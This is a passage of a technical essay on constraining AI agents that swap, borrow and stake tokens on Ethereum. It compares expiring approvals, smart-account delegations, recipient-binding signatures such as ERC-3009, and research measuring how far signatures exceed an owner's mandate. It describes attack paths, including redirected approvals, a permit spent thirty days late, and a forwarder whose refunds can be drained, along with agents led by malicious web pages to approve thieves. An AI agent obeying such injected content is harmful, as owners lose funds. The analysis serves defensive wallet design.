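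A temporary allowance adds to the ordinary allowance instead of replacing it, so a router that already has an unlimited approval keeps it after the transaction. An agent that switched to temporary approvals would therefore need to revoke the old ones first, whereas the batch with a reset clears the router's old approval automatically.

*Transient storage* (2024), by Agustin Aguilar of the wallet company Sequence, warned that temporary approvals create "a false sense of security". Many smart accounts don't send their own transactions. Under Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, services called bundlers collect operations from different users and can put them in one transaction. Transient storage clears when the whole transaction ends, so one user's temporary approval can still be active while other users' operations run.

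Suppose again that the agent approves 12,120 USDC and the swap takes 12,000. The remaining 120 USDC stays approved while the next user's operation runs, and that user can take it if they know of a flaw in the router. Outside code that the router calls during the swap could have the same opportunity, when more of the allowance is unspent. Sequence adds that the owner usually can't stop a bundler from combining particular operations.

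The agent can prevent the first attack by calling `temporaryApprove(router, 0)` at the end of its operation, but it then needs three calls again. A participant in the ERC-7674 thread suggested a function to clear all of an account's temporary approvals between operations. The reply was that developers could consider this later if smart wallets turned out to need it. Sequence had asked Ethereum to postpone transient storage until someone fixed the underlying problem, but Ethereum released it about six weeks after that request.

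Another participant in the ERC-8255 debate, ernestognw, raises a more practical objection. Any account that can use a temporary approval can also batch calls, so it can approve, swap and reset the approval with existing tokens. This seems right to me for a carefully written agent.

ERC-7674 would mainly help a careless agent, because the allowance ends even if the agent forgets to reset it or uses the wrong address in the reset.

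ERC-7674 was still under review in April 2026, two years after Shape and colleagues proposed it. OpenZeppelin's library includes a ready-made version, so developers can easily add it to a new token. Circle supported the idea but did not commit to adding it to USDC.

### Approvals that expire by default

Salem's ERC-8255 puts a time limit on every approval. Each token sets a maximum duration, and an ordinary `approve` lasts that long. With a maximum of one day, an approval that the owner grants at noon stops working just after noon the next day. A new function allows shorter periods, so the swap step could be:

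1. `USDC.approveForDuration(router, 12000, 600)`
2. `router.swap(USDC, stakingToken, 12000, wallet)`

The approval lasts 600 seconds. The approval and the swap can be separate transactions, so the agent doesn't need a wallet that supports batching. The allowance expires even if the agent crashes before the swap. An approval with a duration of zero lasts only for the current block, which suits a batch.

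Approvals made with `permit` would also expire. The coffee merchant from the earlier example would lose access once the token's maximum duration had passed, counted from when someone submitted the signature.

If the approval period is too short, a delayed swap fails. An agent could mistake this for an approval sent to the wrong address, because the token may return the same error for an expired approval as for a missing one. The proposal's `allowanceAndExpiration` function can help tell them apart. If the agent looks up the router and finds 12,000 USDC with a past expiry time, the approval expired before the swap ran. If it finds nothing, the approval may have gone to a different address, and the agent should find out which one before it signs another approval.

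Most of the forum debate was about adoption. ernestognw argued that tokens from before 2020 carry the largest risk from forgotten approvals and will never be redeployed to add the standard. USDT, one of the most widely used tokens, never even added `permit`.

Tokens with upgradeable code are an exception. Ethereum's *ERC-8255* describes a layout that stores the expiry time in the unused upper part of each existing allowance entry. Old approvals for ordinary amounts have zeros there, so they count as expired after the upgrade. Unlimited approvals fill the entire entry and would appear to expire far in the future, so the standard forbids tokens from accepting them on that basis. One upgrade could end years of forgotten approvals, but it could also break applications that still depend on them.

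Some contracts can't renew an approval. A forum participant pointed to MetaMorpho, vault software for the lending protocol Morpho, which gives another contract an unlimited approval at deployment and relies on it never expiring. If the token's approvals expired, this arrangement would stop working, and nobody could change an immutable contract's code to fix it.

The participant agreed with ernestognw that the standard should leave `approve` alone and offer expiring approvals as an extra. Another idea was to make approvals expire only when they came from ordinary accounts, not contracts. But smart accounts are contracts, so approvals by an agent that used one would never expire.

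Salem refused to make expiry optional because wallets and applications had not adopted the safer options they already had, such as batches and temporary approvals. The popularity of unlimited approvals supports this reasoning, since exact approvals were always possible.

Salem added an exception that lets a token ignore the expiry of approvals held by designated "legacy-compatible" spenders. The token's administrator can designate these spenders, or the token can let spenders designate themselves. No spender gets the exception by default, and owners can still revoke these approvals.

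Self-designation looks risky because the exception also revives approvals that have already expired. A thief who had received a redirected approval could designate their own contract and wait as long as necessary. An attacker might also find an old contract with a flaw like the unrestricted `execute` function in the toy lending example and make it designate itself, so that approvals that expired years earlier would work again. The standard acknowledges that a spender could bring back indefinite risk, but leaves the rules for designation to each token. A list controlled by the administrator avoids this particular problem, as long as the administrator chooses well.

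pcaversaccio expects developers to choose the longest duration allowed, because it causes users the least trouble. The standard lets a token set its maximum as high as the duration field goes, which is about 136 years. If a token did that, every plain `approve` would last that long. pcaversaccio predicts that if a token set a short limit instead, projects that disliked it would wrap the token in another one with a longer limit.

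ERC-8255 was a draft in June 2026, a month after Salem published it. Salem later added the exception for older spenders. An earlier draft, ERC-6889, also gave ordinary approvals a default expiry.

### When the spender is wrong

All four mechanisms help against abused approvals. The hacker who took over Furucombo in 2021 could not have used allowances that had already ended. The mechanisms help less against a redirected approval, because the thief can use it as soon as it takes effect.

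The table shows how much USDC the thief can take if the agent approves exactly 12,000 for the wrong address. In the first two cases, the agent still sends the swap request to the real router. In the last, it mistakes the thief's contract for the router and sends the request there too.

| Method | Real router has no allowance | Real router has an old allowance | Swap request also goes to the thief |
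|---|---|---|---|
| Exact approval, sent separately | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Atomic batch with reset | 0 | 0 if the reset names the thief's address, otherwise up to 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Temporary approval in an atomic batch | 0 | 0, unless the thief can act within the same transaction | 12,000 |
| One-day approval, sent separately | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

A batch cancels the wrong approval only if the swap fails, as it does in the first column. In the second column, the outcome depends on whether the thief's allowance ends with the transaction. In the last column, the thief's contract can take all 12,000 USDC before any reset or expiry, but limiting the approval to the exact amount still protects the idle 5,000.

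The last case is an easy mistake for an agent to make, since it may look up the router's address once and use it for both calls. DustSwap advises users to check that the approvals in a batch and the final call name the same router. That check would catch the mismatch in the first two cases but miss the last case, because its addresses match.

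## The view that the account should limit the agent

Designers of smart accounts want the account to hold a list of addresses that the owner chose beforehand and to refuse any call outside it. Such a list would catch an agent that uses the thief's address for both the approval and the swap.

This approach is appealing partly because nobody else has to change anything. Most tokens won't adopt expiring approvals soon, and exchanges and lending pools will keep requesting ordinary ones, but an owner can switch to a different account today. A rule in the account's code also applies regardless of what the model has read, so the account will reject an approval that breaks the rule even if a malicious web page leads the model to request it.

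Algithami describes a private key as a bearer asset: whoever has the key controls everything. A key for an ordinary web service usually covers only certain actions. Smart accounts allow similar limits on a blockchain because they separate the right to act from possession of the owner's key. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, defines four levels of autonomy. At the "delegated" level, an agent carries out many kinds of transactions within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically. Supporters of smart accounts think a contract should enforce those constraints.

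### How a call reaches the account

The agent gets its own key, often called a session key because it works only for a limited time. The owner's tokens stay in the smart account, and a permission contract checks the agent's requests to the account.

McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7710*, propose a standard way to do this, which is still a draft. The owner signs a delegation to the agent's address, with conditions called caveats. In MetaMask's version, an approval for the exchange's router would go through these steps:

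1. The agent calls `redeemDelegations` on the permission contract, or "delegation manager". It supplies the signed delegation and the call it wants, `USDC.approve(router, 12000)`.
2. The manager checks that the delegation is valid and that this agent may use it.
3. For each caveat, the manager calls a small contract called an enforcer. One enforcer might check the target address, and another the time.
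4. If every enforcer accepts the call, the manager has the account make it. The USDC contract sees the account as the caller and records the approval.
5. Enforcers can run a second check afterwards, for example on the account's balances.

According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, a single failed check cancels the whole redemption. A delegation without caveats lets the agent do anything the account can do. The wallet provider Dynamic reserves unrestricted delegations for trusted settings, such as agent wallets that the developer controls. But controlling the wallet doesn't give the developer control over the model's decisions, so the wallet of an agent that reads web pages doesn't seem to qualify as a trusted setting.

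The limits apply only to the session key. The owner's key keeps its full power, even if an ordinary account has adopted smart-account code through EIP-7702. An agent that holds the owner's key can bypass the delegation manager and sign transactions directly.

### Roles and permission requests

Safe, a widely used smart account, lets owners attach modules that can act for the account. Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* describes a module that lets an address with a given role make certain calls without being an owner of the Safe. The owner chooses the contracts, functions and argument values for each role. One condition, `EqualToAvatar`, requires an argument to be the account's own address, which is useful for the argument that sets a swap's recipient. Roles can also have spending limits. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* explains that a limit can apply once or refill at regular intervals.

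An agent also needs a way to request permissions. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), another draft, proposes a standard request that an application sends to a wallet. The request names the agent's session account, the type of permission and any rules, such as an expiry time. If the owner agrees, the wallet returns data that the agent can use with an ERC-7710 delegation manager. MetaMask supports these requests, as does the wallet described in TokenPocket's *Request Execution Permissions*.

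A wallet may grant a different amount from the one the agent requested, so the agent has to read the reply. The current text of Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-7715* includes an example in which the reply grants 65,536 times the requested amount, even though the request ruled out adjustments. This is probably a mistake in the example, but an agent that assumed it had received what it requested would miss the difference. *ERC-7715* also leaves enforcement to the wallet and acknowledges that users must trust the wallet's code.

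The available permission types don't fit the swap step well. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference* includes an ERC-20 allowance that permits transfers up to a total amount. An agent could use it to move 12,000 USDC into its own account and trade there, but the owner's account would have no control over the trade. The owner needs a more detailed delegation to control the approval and the swap.

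### A delegation for the swap step

A call reaches a contract as a string of bytes. The first four identify the method, and each simple argument after that takes 32. In `approve(spender, value)`, the spender starts at byte 4 and the amount at byte 36. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists the `allowedCalldata` caveat, which requires the bytes at a chosen position to match a value set by the owner.

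MetaMask's *Use the function call scope* notes that `allowedCalldata` doesn't support several methods in one delegation. The owner therefore signs one delegation for the approval and another for the swap:

| Limit | Approval | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed contract | USDC | Router |
| Allowed method | `approve` | `swap` |
| Argument at byte 4 | Spender: router | Token to sell: USDC |
| Argument at byte 36 | Amount: 12,000 USDC | Token to buy: staking token |
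| Argument at byte 68 | None | Amount: 12,000 USDC |
| Argument at byte 100 | None | Recipient: the owner's account |
| Time window | Next 10 minutes | Next 10 minutes |
| Number of calls | 1 | 1 |
| Ether the call can send | 0 | 0 |

The agent can redeem both delegations in one transaction. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-7710*, the current text, requires such a batch to be atomic.

`allowedCalldata` requires the amount to match exactly and doesn't set a maximum, so an agent can't use these delegations to swap 11,950 USDC. MetaMask's `erc20TransferAmount` caveat caps a total, but as You and colleagues point out, it restricts the agent to `transfer` and so can't cap an approval. Roles are more flexible here, since Gnosis Guild lets owners set thresholds for arguments.

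Like the deadline on a `permit`, the time window limits only when the agent can grant the approval. If the agent redeems the approval delegation and then crashes, the router keeps its 12,000 USDC allowance after the ten minutes are over.

The owner can prevent this with a stricter caveat, `exactExecutionBatch`, which fixes a whole list of calls, such as the earlier batch of approval, swap and reset. In the default execution mode, the agent can then make all three calls or none. But the owner has to know every argument in advance. Real swaps usually include a minimum price that changes with each quote, so the owner would be signing something close to the transaction itself. Some routers also take the trade's route as an argument of variable length. MetaMask advises against checking such arguments with `allowedCalldata`, because the process is "tedious and error-prone".

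MetaMask also has a caveat that lets an agent revoke approvals and do nothing else, but using it for the reset can make the batch fail. *Caveats Enforcers*, a guide in MetaMask's code repository, explains that the enforcer requires an existing allowance above zero. If the agent redeems a revocation delegation right after the swap, and the swap has used all 12,000 USDC, the allowance is already zero, so the check fails and cancels the approval and the swap too. A delegation fixed to the call `approve(router, 0)` avoids the problem.

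### Rules that combine badly

Suppose the owner also wants the agent to pay a data provider in USDC. The owner allows calls to the USDC contract and fixes the argument at byte 4 to the provider's address. For `transfer(to, value)`, this ensures that only the provider can receive the payment.

But if the owner forgets to restrict which methods the agent can call, the agent can also call `approve`. The spender is at byte 4 of that call, where the owner's rule requires the provider's address, so the rule lets the agent approve the provider for an unlimited amount. The provider, or a thief with the provider's key, can then send the account's USDC to any address. In the example, the account holds 17,000 USDC right after the loan.

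You et al. describe this error and treat the recipient as fixed only if `transfer` is the sole allowed method. An agent that needs both methods should have a separate delegation for each, one with the provider as recipient and one with the router as spender.

A developer could easily leave out a needed limit. The first code example in MetaMask's documentation for delegating `approve` specifies the USDC contract and the method, but no spender or amount. Later examples add those limits, but a developer who copied only the first would let the agent approve any address to spend all the account's USDC. The same omission would be worse on Compound III, where `approve` on the main contract gives the spender control of the collateral.

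Other combinations cause subtler problems:

- A limit of 12,000 USDC per day sounds like a limit of 12,000. Over seven days it allows 84,000, or 96,000 if the permission starts partway through one daily period and ends partway through another.
- Two delegations in a chain might each require an account to gain 1,000 tokens. With MetaMask's regular balance checks, a single gain of 1,000 can satisfy both. MetaMask has other enforcers that add the requirements together.
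- An owner can cancel many delegations at once by increasing a counter. If the caveat that checks the counter sits inside an "either of these conditions" caveat, it uses a different counter. The owner's usual cancellation then has no effect on that delegation.
- A caveat can restrict who redeems a delegation, but an agent with a smart account may be able to delegate its powers to someone else. HackQuest's *Redelegator Finance* describes a project that does this deliberately, passing ever smaller budgets to agents for trading, staking and yield. The original caveats still apply, but the owner may not know who is using them.

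Permission code can also have flaws. In *MetaMask Delegation Framework*, Yang and Kravchenko (2024) reviewed recent changes to MetaMask's contracts and found that two enforcers for NFT balances could give misleading results if another contract changed the balance during a call. MetaMask acknowledged the issue. The reviewers also found two enforcers that read a call's data before checking its length, which MetaMask fixed. They rated both findings minor, but the review took only five person-days and covered only part of the code. Zellic found a clearer example of a permission that allowed more than it appeared to in Hyperbeat Pay, where a function ignored the borrowing limit the user had entered.

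### What the account can and can't stop

The delegations in the table would stop most of the losses from a redirected swap approval. If the agent tries to approve the thief, the call and any retry with the same address fail because the address at byte 4 doesn't match the router's. If the agent mistakes the thief's contract for the router and uses it for both calls, the account rejects both. A similar delegation for the loan, limited to one call for 12,000 USDC, would block the second loan of 6,750 USDC. Together, these delegations would prevent the sequence that cost the owner $23,750.

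This view assumes that the account's rules contain the right address. If the agent's software looks up the thief's address and puts it in the permission request, the account will allow approvals to the thief and block those to the real router. The owner's best chance to notice is when the wallet displays the request. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal requires wallets to show permissions clearly because a malicious application could trick users into granting broad ones.

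An agent can also ask for more permissions, and the current ERC-7710 text from Ethereum Improvement Proposals suggests that developers consider "retry logic with escalating permission requests". This helps when a limit is too tight, but it resembles responding to a failed swap by approving again. An owner who has already accepted several harmless requests may not look closely at the next one.

An allowlist doesn't help if a contract on it fails. It would have accepted the approvals that users gave to Furucombo. A limit on the amount would have reduced the losses, with or without a smart account.

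The contract can also change after the owner lists it. Many DeFi contracts are proxies, which keep the same address but forward calls to code that an administrator can replace. A caveat that checks only the address doesn't verify that the code behind it is still the code the owner trusted.

Finally, the agent can do harm with a call that follows every rule. The table doesn't set a minimum for the staking tokens the swap must return. An attacker could move the exchange's price just before the swap, and the account might receive far less than $12,000 worth of tokens. MetaMask's balance-change caveat can require a minimum increase, but MetaMask cautions that caveats don't guarantee the final state, because a later action in the same transaction could move the tokens again.

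### The cost of listing contracts

An agent looking for the best return might select a vault that opened yesterday. With an allowlist, the agent has to wait until the owner adds the vault and the required approvals.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) accepts this drawback for its endowment. Its members vote on a policy, and karpatkey, the firm that manages the money, can execute only the transactions that the policy allows. ENS's *[EP 5.12] [Executable] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* explains that a Zodiac role enforces this. The role has to include each contract before karpatkey can use it. For example, *Self Audit*, which covers the third update to an earlier version of the permissions, lists Compound's WETH market among the new entries. Updating the rules this way is probably workable for a treasury, but an agent that tries a new vault every week would need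 new rules every week.

Owners may choose broad rules because they take less effort. Ava Protocol's *Permissions & Limits* describes the standard permission for an automation service. With one signature per account and network, the owner lets the service approve and send major tokens, trade on Uniswap and use Aave for 365 days, with no spending limit. This covers most of the example workflow but also allows far more than the workflow needs. Owners can turn it off and choose narrower permissions, which list the allowed contracts and set a total limit, such as 500 USDC. As with unlimited approvals, the safer option takes extra work.

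### A separate account for the workflow

The owner can avoid much of this work by limiting how much money the agent controls instead of which calls it can make. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* describes a Safe module that gives another address full control over a set amount of tokens. Similarly, the owner can transfer what the workflow needs into a separate account and let the agent use it freely.

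In the example, the owner moves the 10 WETH to a new account and leaves the 5,000 idle USDC where it is. If the agent grants the thief an unlimited approval and borrows twice, the thief takes 12,000 + 6,750 = 18,750 USDC instead of 23,750. Even if the agent loses everything in the new account, the owner keeps the 5,000 USDC, because the lender can take only the account's collateral. This protection applies to any contract the agent uses, so it doesn't require a list of contracts.

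The agent can still access $25,000, most of the owner's money. The owner can reduce this exposure with the Aave credit delegation described earlier, which keeps the WETH out of the agent's account. With borrowing capped at 12,000 USDC, the agent can lose at most $12,000, apart from interest and price changes.

The protection weakens if the owner reuses the account, because approvals left over from one workflow also cover the next one's tokens. A new account for each workflow avoids this. An owner could also use detailed delegations for familiar protocols and a separate account, holding perhaps $500, for trying new ones.

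## The view that a signature should name the recipient

A rule in the account can limit the agent to approving only the exchange's real router, but the router can still send the approved tokens to any address. You et al., four computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame, think a wallet that serves an agent should refuse to sign an approval that allows this. They want wallets to judge a signature by every transfer it makes possible, rather than by how well the fields on the screen match the owner's instructions.

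They make the argument in two papers from November 2026, both about agents that pay merchants in stablecoins such as USDC.

### Authority closure

The argument starts from the owner's mandate, which You and colleagues write as

M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

Here c is the blockchain, a is the token, Y is the set of addresses that may receive it, κ is the maximum total amount that may move, and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the time window. For the swap in the example, the mandate could be Ethereum, USDC, the router, 12,000 and the next ten minutes. ⟦M⟧ is the set of all transfer sequences that stay within these limits.

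The wallet then signs an object σ, such as a transaction or a `permit` message. The authority closure of σ, written Auth(σ), is the set of all transfer sequences out of the wallet that an attacker could cause with σ and no other signature from the owner. The attacker may control the agent, the merchant and the spender, and decides when and how often to use the signature. You et al. assume, however, that the token contracts and other shared infrastructure work as written.

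The object "refines" the mandate if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

The condition is that the owner allowed everything an attacker could do with the signature. A signature that permits a single forbidden transfer fails, even if the spender is honest today.

### Name, cap and expire

You et al. prove that a signed object can refine a mandate only if it fixes who receives the tokens, limits the total, and keeps every transfer inside the time window. These limits can come from the signed fields or from trusted contract code that processes them. The theorem assumes that the mandate itself has a finite list of recipients, a cap and an end date, and that the wallet holds more than the cap.

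The proof constructs an attack for each missing condition. If the spender can pick the recipient, it picks an address outside Y. If nothing limits the total, it keeps drawing until the total exceeds κ. If nothing limits the time, it waits until after t₁ to draw.

Ordinary approvals and `permit` messages fail because they neither fix the recipient nor set an expiry for the allowance, and unlimited ones also don't cap the total. Permit2 allowances and signature transfers without a witness do expire, but they fail because the spender still picks the recipient. No choice of spender, amount or deadline fixes this. The theorem exempts approvals for Permit2 itself, which don't allow any transfer without a further signature.

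One could object that it doesn't matter where a merchant sends money the owner was going to pay anyway. You et al. therefore also test a relaxed definition, under which a transfer counts as paying the merchant if the merchant chose its destination. Permit2 allowances and signature transfers can meet this definition, but approvals and `permit` messages still can't, because they don't expire.

In the borrow, swap and stake workflow, the approvals at steps 1, 4 and 6 fail under both definitions. A wallet that applied the rule strictly would block correct approvals as well as redirected ones.

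### A permit for 285.09 USDC

In one test case, an apparently correct signature failed. The mandate allowed a payment of up to 285.09 USDC to a merchant within 46.4 hours. The wallet signed a `permit` for exactly that amount, with the merchant as spender and a 30.8-hour deadline, inside the window.

The attack program immediately submitted the `permit`, which created the allowance. It did not use the allowance until day 31.9, 30 days after the mandate had ended, when it sent 285.09 USDC to the attacker's address.

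This `permit` passed a check of its displayed fields and expiry, a simulation, and a policy that allowed only known addresses. You et al. suggest that a wallet describe a permission like their 25 USDC example as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

The expiring approvals in ERC-8255 would have shortened the attack but not prevented it, because an approval's time limit starts only when someone submits the `permit`. With a one-day maximum, an attacker who submitted this `permit` at the last moment could spend the money until hour 54.8, more than eight hours after the mandate ended, and could still send it anywhere.

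### The Closure study

Closure, a checker built by You and colleagues, applies their definition to 13 kinds of signed object. For each object, it works out the chain, the token, the possible recipients, the largest possible total and the period in which transfers can happen. It accepts the object only if all of these fit the mandate. If the object depends on contract code that Closure doesn't recognize, it treats that code as offering no protection.

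To test it, they generated 2,130 objects. Some were correct, and others contained a deliberate mistake, such as a look-alike address, an amount with the wrong number of decimals or an unlimited approval. They then ran 62,979 attack programs on a local test blockchain. Each program performed up to eight operations in sequence, such as submitting the object, moving the clock forward or spending an allowance.

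For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program moved tokens in a way the mandate forbade. The table shows how many of these unauthorized objects each check accepted.

| Check | Unauthorized objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and reject leftover or new allowances | 630 |
| Apply a policy on addresses, amounts and tokens | 646 |
| Match the displayed fields to the mandate | 570 |
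| Match the fields and the expiry | 295 |
| Match both, and allow only kinds of object that can refine a mandate | 175 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 safe objects, while the policy check wrongly rejected 108 of them.

Simulation does badly because it runs only one of the ways someone could use a signature. Submitting a `permit` moves no tokens, so a simulation that checks only balances shows no problem. Checking each signature separately also misses some mistakes. If a payment seems to have failed and the agent signs a second one, each signature can look correct even though together they authorize twice the intended amount.

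You and colleagues chose the kinds of mistake and generated a fixed number of each, so the study can't show how often agents make them, and the 840 doesn't mean that simulation misses half of all bad signatures in practice. They also wrote Closure and most of the attacks, so the attacks could have missed the same problems that Closure does. To check for this, they used an automated testing tool to generate new attacks on a sample of 71 objects. It broke 49 of the 56 unauthorized ones and none of the safe ones. They also weakened Closure's rules one at a time in 22 ways, and their tests detected every change except one that made no practical difference. These results are good evidence that Closure reads the contracts correctly.

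The study also shows that the same mistake can lead to very different losses. USDC uses six decimal places, so software that assumes 18 produces an amount a trillion times too large. A transfer of that amount fails because the wallet doesn't hold enough USDC, but an approval succeeds and works like an unlimited one, which in the example would expose all 17,000 USDC.

### The authority gap

You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, measure how far different signatures exceed a mandate. They call the excess the authority gap:

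Ex(M, σ) = Auth(σ) ∖ Auth(M)

This is everything the signature makes possible that the mandate does not allow. The mandate here is narrower than before and allows only one payment of an exact amount to one merchant for one order, submitted by a particular party.

They divide the possible violations into nine classes. The table gives their results for approvals and for Permit2 signature transfers without a witness.

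| Violation | Exact approval or `permit` | Unlimited approval | Permit2 signature transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee: the tokens go to someone else | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Overdraw: one transfer is too large | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
| Total: the transfers add up to too much | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
| Late: a transfer happens after the deadline | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
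| Redeemer: the wrong party triggers the transfer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Order: the payment counts toward a different order | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Chain: the transfer happens on another blockchain | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Residual: more transfers are possible after the payment | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
| Revoke: a transfer happens after the owner cancels | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

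An unlimited approval leaves six of the nine classes open, and an exact one leaves three. Cancelling works only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the transfer does.

You et al. tried these attacks on contract code copied from Base, with 300 random mandates for each combination of signature and violation. All 31,800 trials matched their predictions. Within each combination the attack either always worked or never did, so they recommend reading the results as 106 separate checks of the code.

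The nine classes in the table don't cover every case. For example, a spender with an approval for 10 tokens can take 5 twice, which breaks a mandate for a single payment of 10.

### Signatures that fix the recipient

USDC already supports a signature that meets all three conditions. Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, which some sources call EIP-3009, defines a function named `transferWithAuthorization`. The owner signs six fields:

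- `from`, the owner's address
- `to`, the recipient
- `value`, the exact amount
- `validAfter` and `validBefore`, the time window
- `nonce`, a random number that the token contract accepts only once

Anyone can submit the signed message. The token contract checks the signature, the time and the nonce, then moves the exact amount to the recipient named in the message. The transfer doesn't create an allowance, so there is nothing to revoke afterwards. Circle recommends the function for checkouts.

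Anyone can submit a `transferWithAuthorization` message, so someone other than the merchant can trigger the payment at an awkward moment. ERC-3009 also has `receiveWithAuthorization`, which works only if the recipient submits the message. Of the nine violations, `transferWithAuthorization` still allows those in the redeemer and order classes, while `receiveWithAuthorization` allows only those in the order class.

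Agents already use ERC-3009 widely for small payments. You et al. sampled 26,653 of these signatures that people and agents used on Base between May and November 2026. Anyone could have submitted at least 98.7% of them. Nearly all those the researchers could decode came through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web resources. The median payment was about half a cent. The 12,000 USDC swap is roughly two million times larger, so a thief would have much more reason to look for weaknesses.

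ERC-3009 works only for tokens that implement it. For others, x402's *Networks & Token Support* describes a fallback that uses Permit2 and a settlement contract. The owner signs a Permit2 transfer that names the settlement contract as spender, with the merchant's address in the witness. The settlement contract reads that address and passes it to Permit2 as the recipient.

The witness protects the owner only if the settlement contract enforces it. Permit2 checks that the owner signed the witness, but leaves the spender's code to interpret and enforce it. In the Closure study, You and colleagues wrote a look-alike contract that accepted the same kind of witness, ignored the address in it and could send the tokens anywhere. Simulation accepted all 30 signatures that named this contract. Closure rejected them because the look-alike wasn't on its list of settlement contracts with trusted code.

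### Swaps and deposits

Both papers study payments to a known merchant, and neither tests a swap or a deposit, so readers can only infer how well the argument applies to DeFi.

A payment is complete when the merchant has the money, but in a swap the owner also expects something in return. A mandate as You and colleagues define it covers only the tokens that leave the wallet, so a contract that took 12,000 USDC within the ten minutes and returned nothing would still satisfy the mandate.

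Ethereum includes an example of how ERC-3009 could work with existing DeFi contracts. It puts a small "forwarder" contract between the wallet and the protocol. Adapted to the swap, the steps would be:

1. The owner signs an authorization for 12,000 USDC with the forwarder as recipient.
2. The forwarder calls `receiveWithAuthorization` and takes the USDC.
3. The forwarder approves the router to spend its own USDC, and calls the swap.
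4. The forwarder sends the staking tokens, and any USDC left over, to the wallet.

This would help considerably with abused approvals. The router never gets an allowance from the wallet, so a flaw in the router next year couldn't expose the wallet's USDC. It also limits the damage if the agent names a thief as the recipient. The thief gets 12,000 USDC but can't take the idle 5,000 or any USDC that arrives later unless the agent signs again.

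But the fourth step, in which the owner gets something back, depends entirely on the forwarder's code. This can easily go wrong in Ethereum's own example. If the agent mistakenly signs the `transferWithAuthorization` version, an attacker who sees the signature can submit it directly to the USDC contract. The 12,000 USDC then goes to the forwarder, but the swap never runs. Ethereum warns that money can get stuck this way.

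The example forwarder also refunds its entire leftover balance to whoever uses it next. The attacker could therefore deposit 1 USDC and collect the owner's 12,000. The owner would lose the money even though their signature named the right recipient, amount and time.

A thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, *Using the ERC 3009 permit nonce for intent witness data*, proposes that the signature also cover what the owner receives in the swap. Instead of a random nonce, the owner signs a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token to buy, the minimum amount and a random number. The exchange recomputes the hash before it takes the money. If someone has changed the minimum, the hash no longer matches and the signature doesn't work.

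The drawback is that the wallet shows the owner only a long string labeled "nonce", which a malicious website could use to hide terrible terms. One participant in the thread suggested accepting such signatures only for small amounts of USDC, and noted that a malicious `to` address probably wouldn't raise more alarm in current wallets than a malicious nonce.

You and colleagues ran into the display problem with MandateLock, a contract they wrote for payments. It recomputes a similar hash, takes the USDC and forwards the exact amount to the merchant in the same call. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. But when they opened the request in MetaMask, the screen showed MandateLock as the recipient instead of the merchant. MandateLock can be very short because it sends out the same token and amount it takes in. A swap contract has to handle changing prices and other contracts,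 which leaves more room for mistakes.

A swap can be safe even if the signature doesn't name who receives the owner's tokens. UniswapX, Uniswap's system for signed trade orders, uses the whole order as a Permit2 witness. According to Uniswap, a contract called a reactor takes the owner's tokens and sends them to a "fill contract", which carries out the trade. The reactor then checks that the promised tokens have reached the right recipients.

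The trader who fills the order chooses the fill contract, so the owner's signature doesn't name the address that receives the USDC. The order doesn't meet the strict definition, but the owner is better protected than with the flawed forwarder because the reactor checks what comes back. For a swap, that check seems more important than naming the recipient of the input.

Ordinary swaps through Uniswap's Universal Router also fail the strict definition. The owner signs a Permit2 message that limits the amount and time, but the router chooses where the tokens go, so safety depends on the router's code. Uniswap warns that if a router accepts any valid Permit2 signature without checking who is calling, an attacker can reuse someone else's signature and redirect the tokens. The Universal Router prevents this by treating the caller as the token owner.

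Most of the workflow still needs approvals. The deposit at step 2 needs an approval for WETH, which doesn't support `permit`. Foundry's *Arbitrary from in transferFrom used with permit* explains that a call to `permit` on WETH appears to succeed but does nothing. If a contract relies on that call and lets its caller choose whose tokens to move, anyone can use the contract to spend an allowance that another user granted it earlier.

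The vault at step 7 raises a similar difficulty. *ERC-4626* (Santoro, t11s and colleagues, 2021), the common standard for vaults, requires every vault to accept deposits through ordinary approvals. A vault may also accept tokens it already holds when the deposit call runs, but an agent can't count on that.

An atomic batch of approval, swap and reset could be a reasonable substitute. It isn't among the 13 kinds of object that Closure covers, but the approval inside it ends with the transaction, which removes the long wait that made the 285.09 USDC theft possible. The router's code would still determine where the tokens go.

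A new vault is the hardest case. Santoro and colleagues expect users to inspect a vault's code before they deposit, and warn that a malicious vault could offer all the standard functions without behaving as the standard requires. If the agent deposits $12,000 worth of staking tokens in such a vault, using a signature that names it as recipient, the tokens go to the address the owner approved. Closure would reject a witness signature for a contract that isn't on its list, but someone would have to review the vault and add it before the agent could use it.

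## The view that each transaction's result should be enforced

A malicious vault can pass every check on its address and the amount, because the loss comes from its own code. Some researchers and Ethereum developers therefore want the account to examine what a transaction has done and cancel it if the result breaks the owner's policy.

A contract can enforce a transaction's result because it can still undo the transaction's effects after the calls have run. A post-condition is a check made at that point, such as "the wallet has gained at least 2,900 vault shares". If the check fails, none of the calls take effect and the sender loses only the fee.

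Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025) argue in *EIP-7906* that users and wallets can do very little to analyze the code a transaction will run, so people sign blindly. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue more broadly against lists of permitted actions, because whoever writes such a list has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. With a self-driving car, it's easy to say that a crash is unsafe but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering leads to one. They propose making the agent prove, before each call, that the call stays within an agreed limit, such as a total budget. The proof relies on a model of what the call might do, and that model is hard to write for a vault nobody has reviewed.

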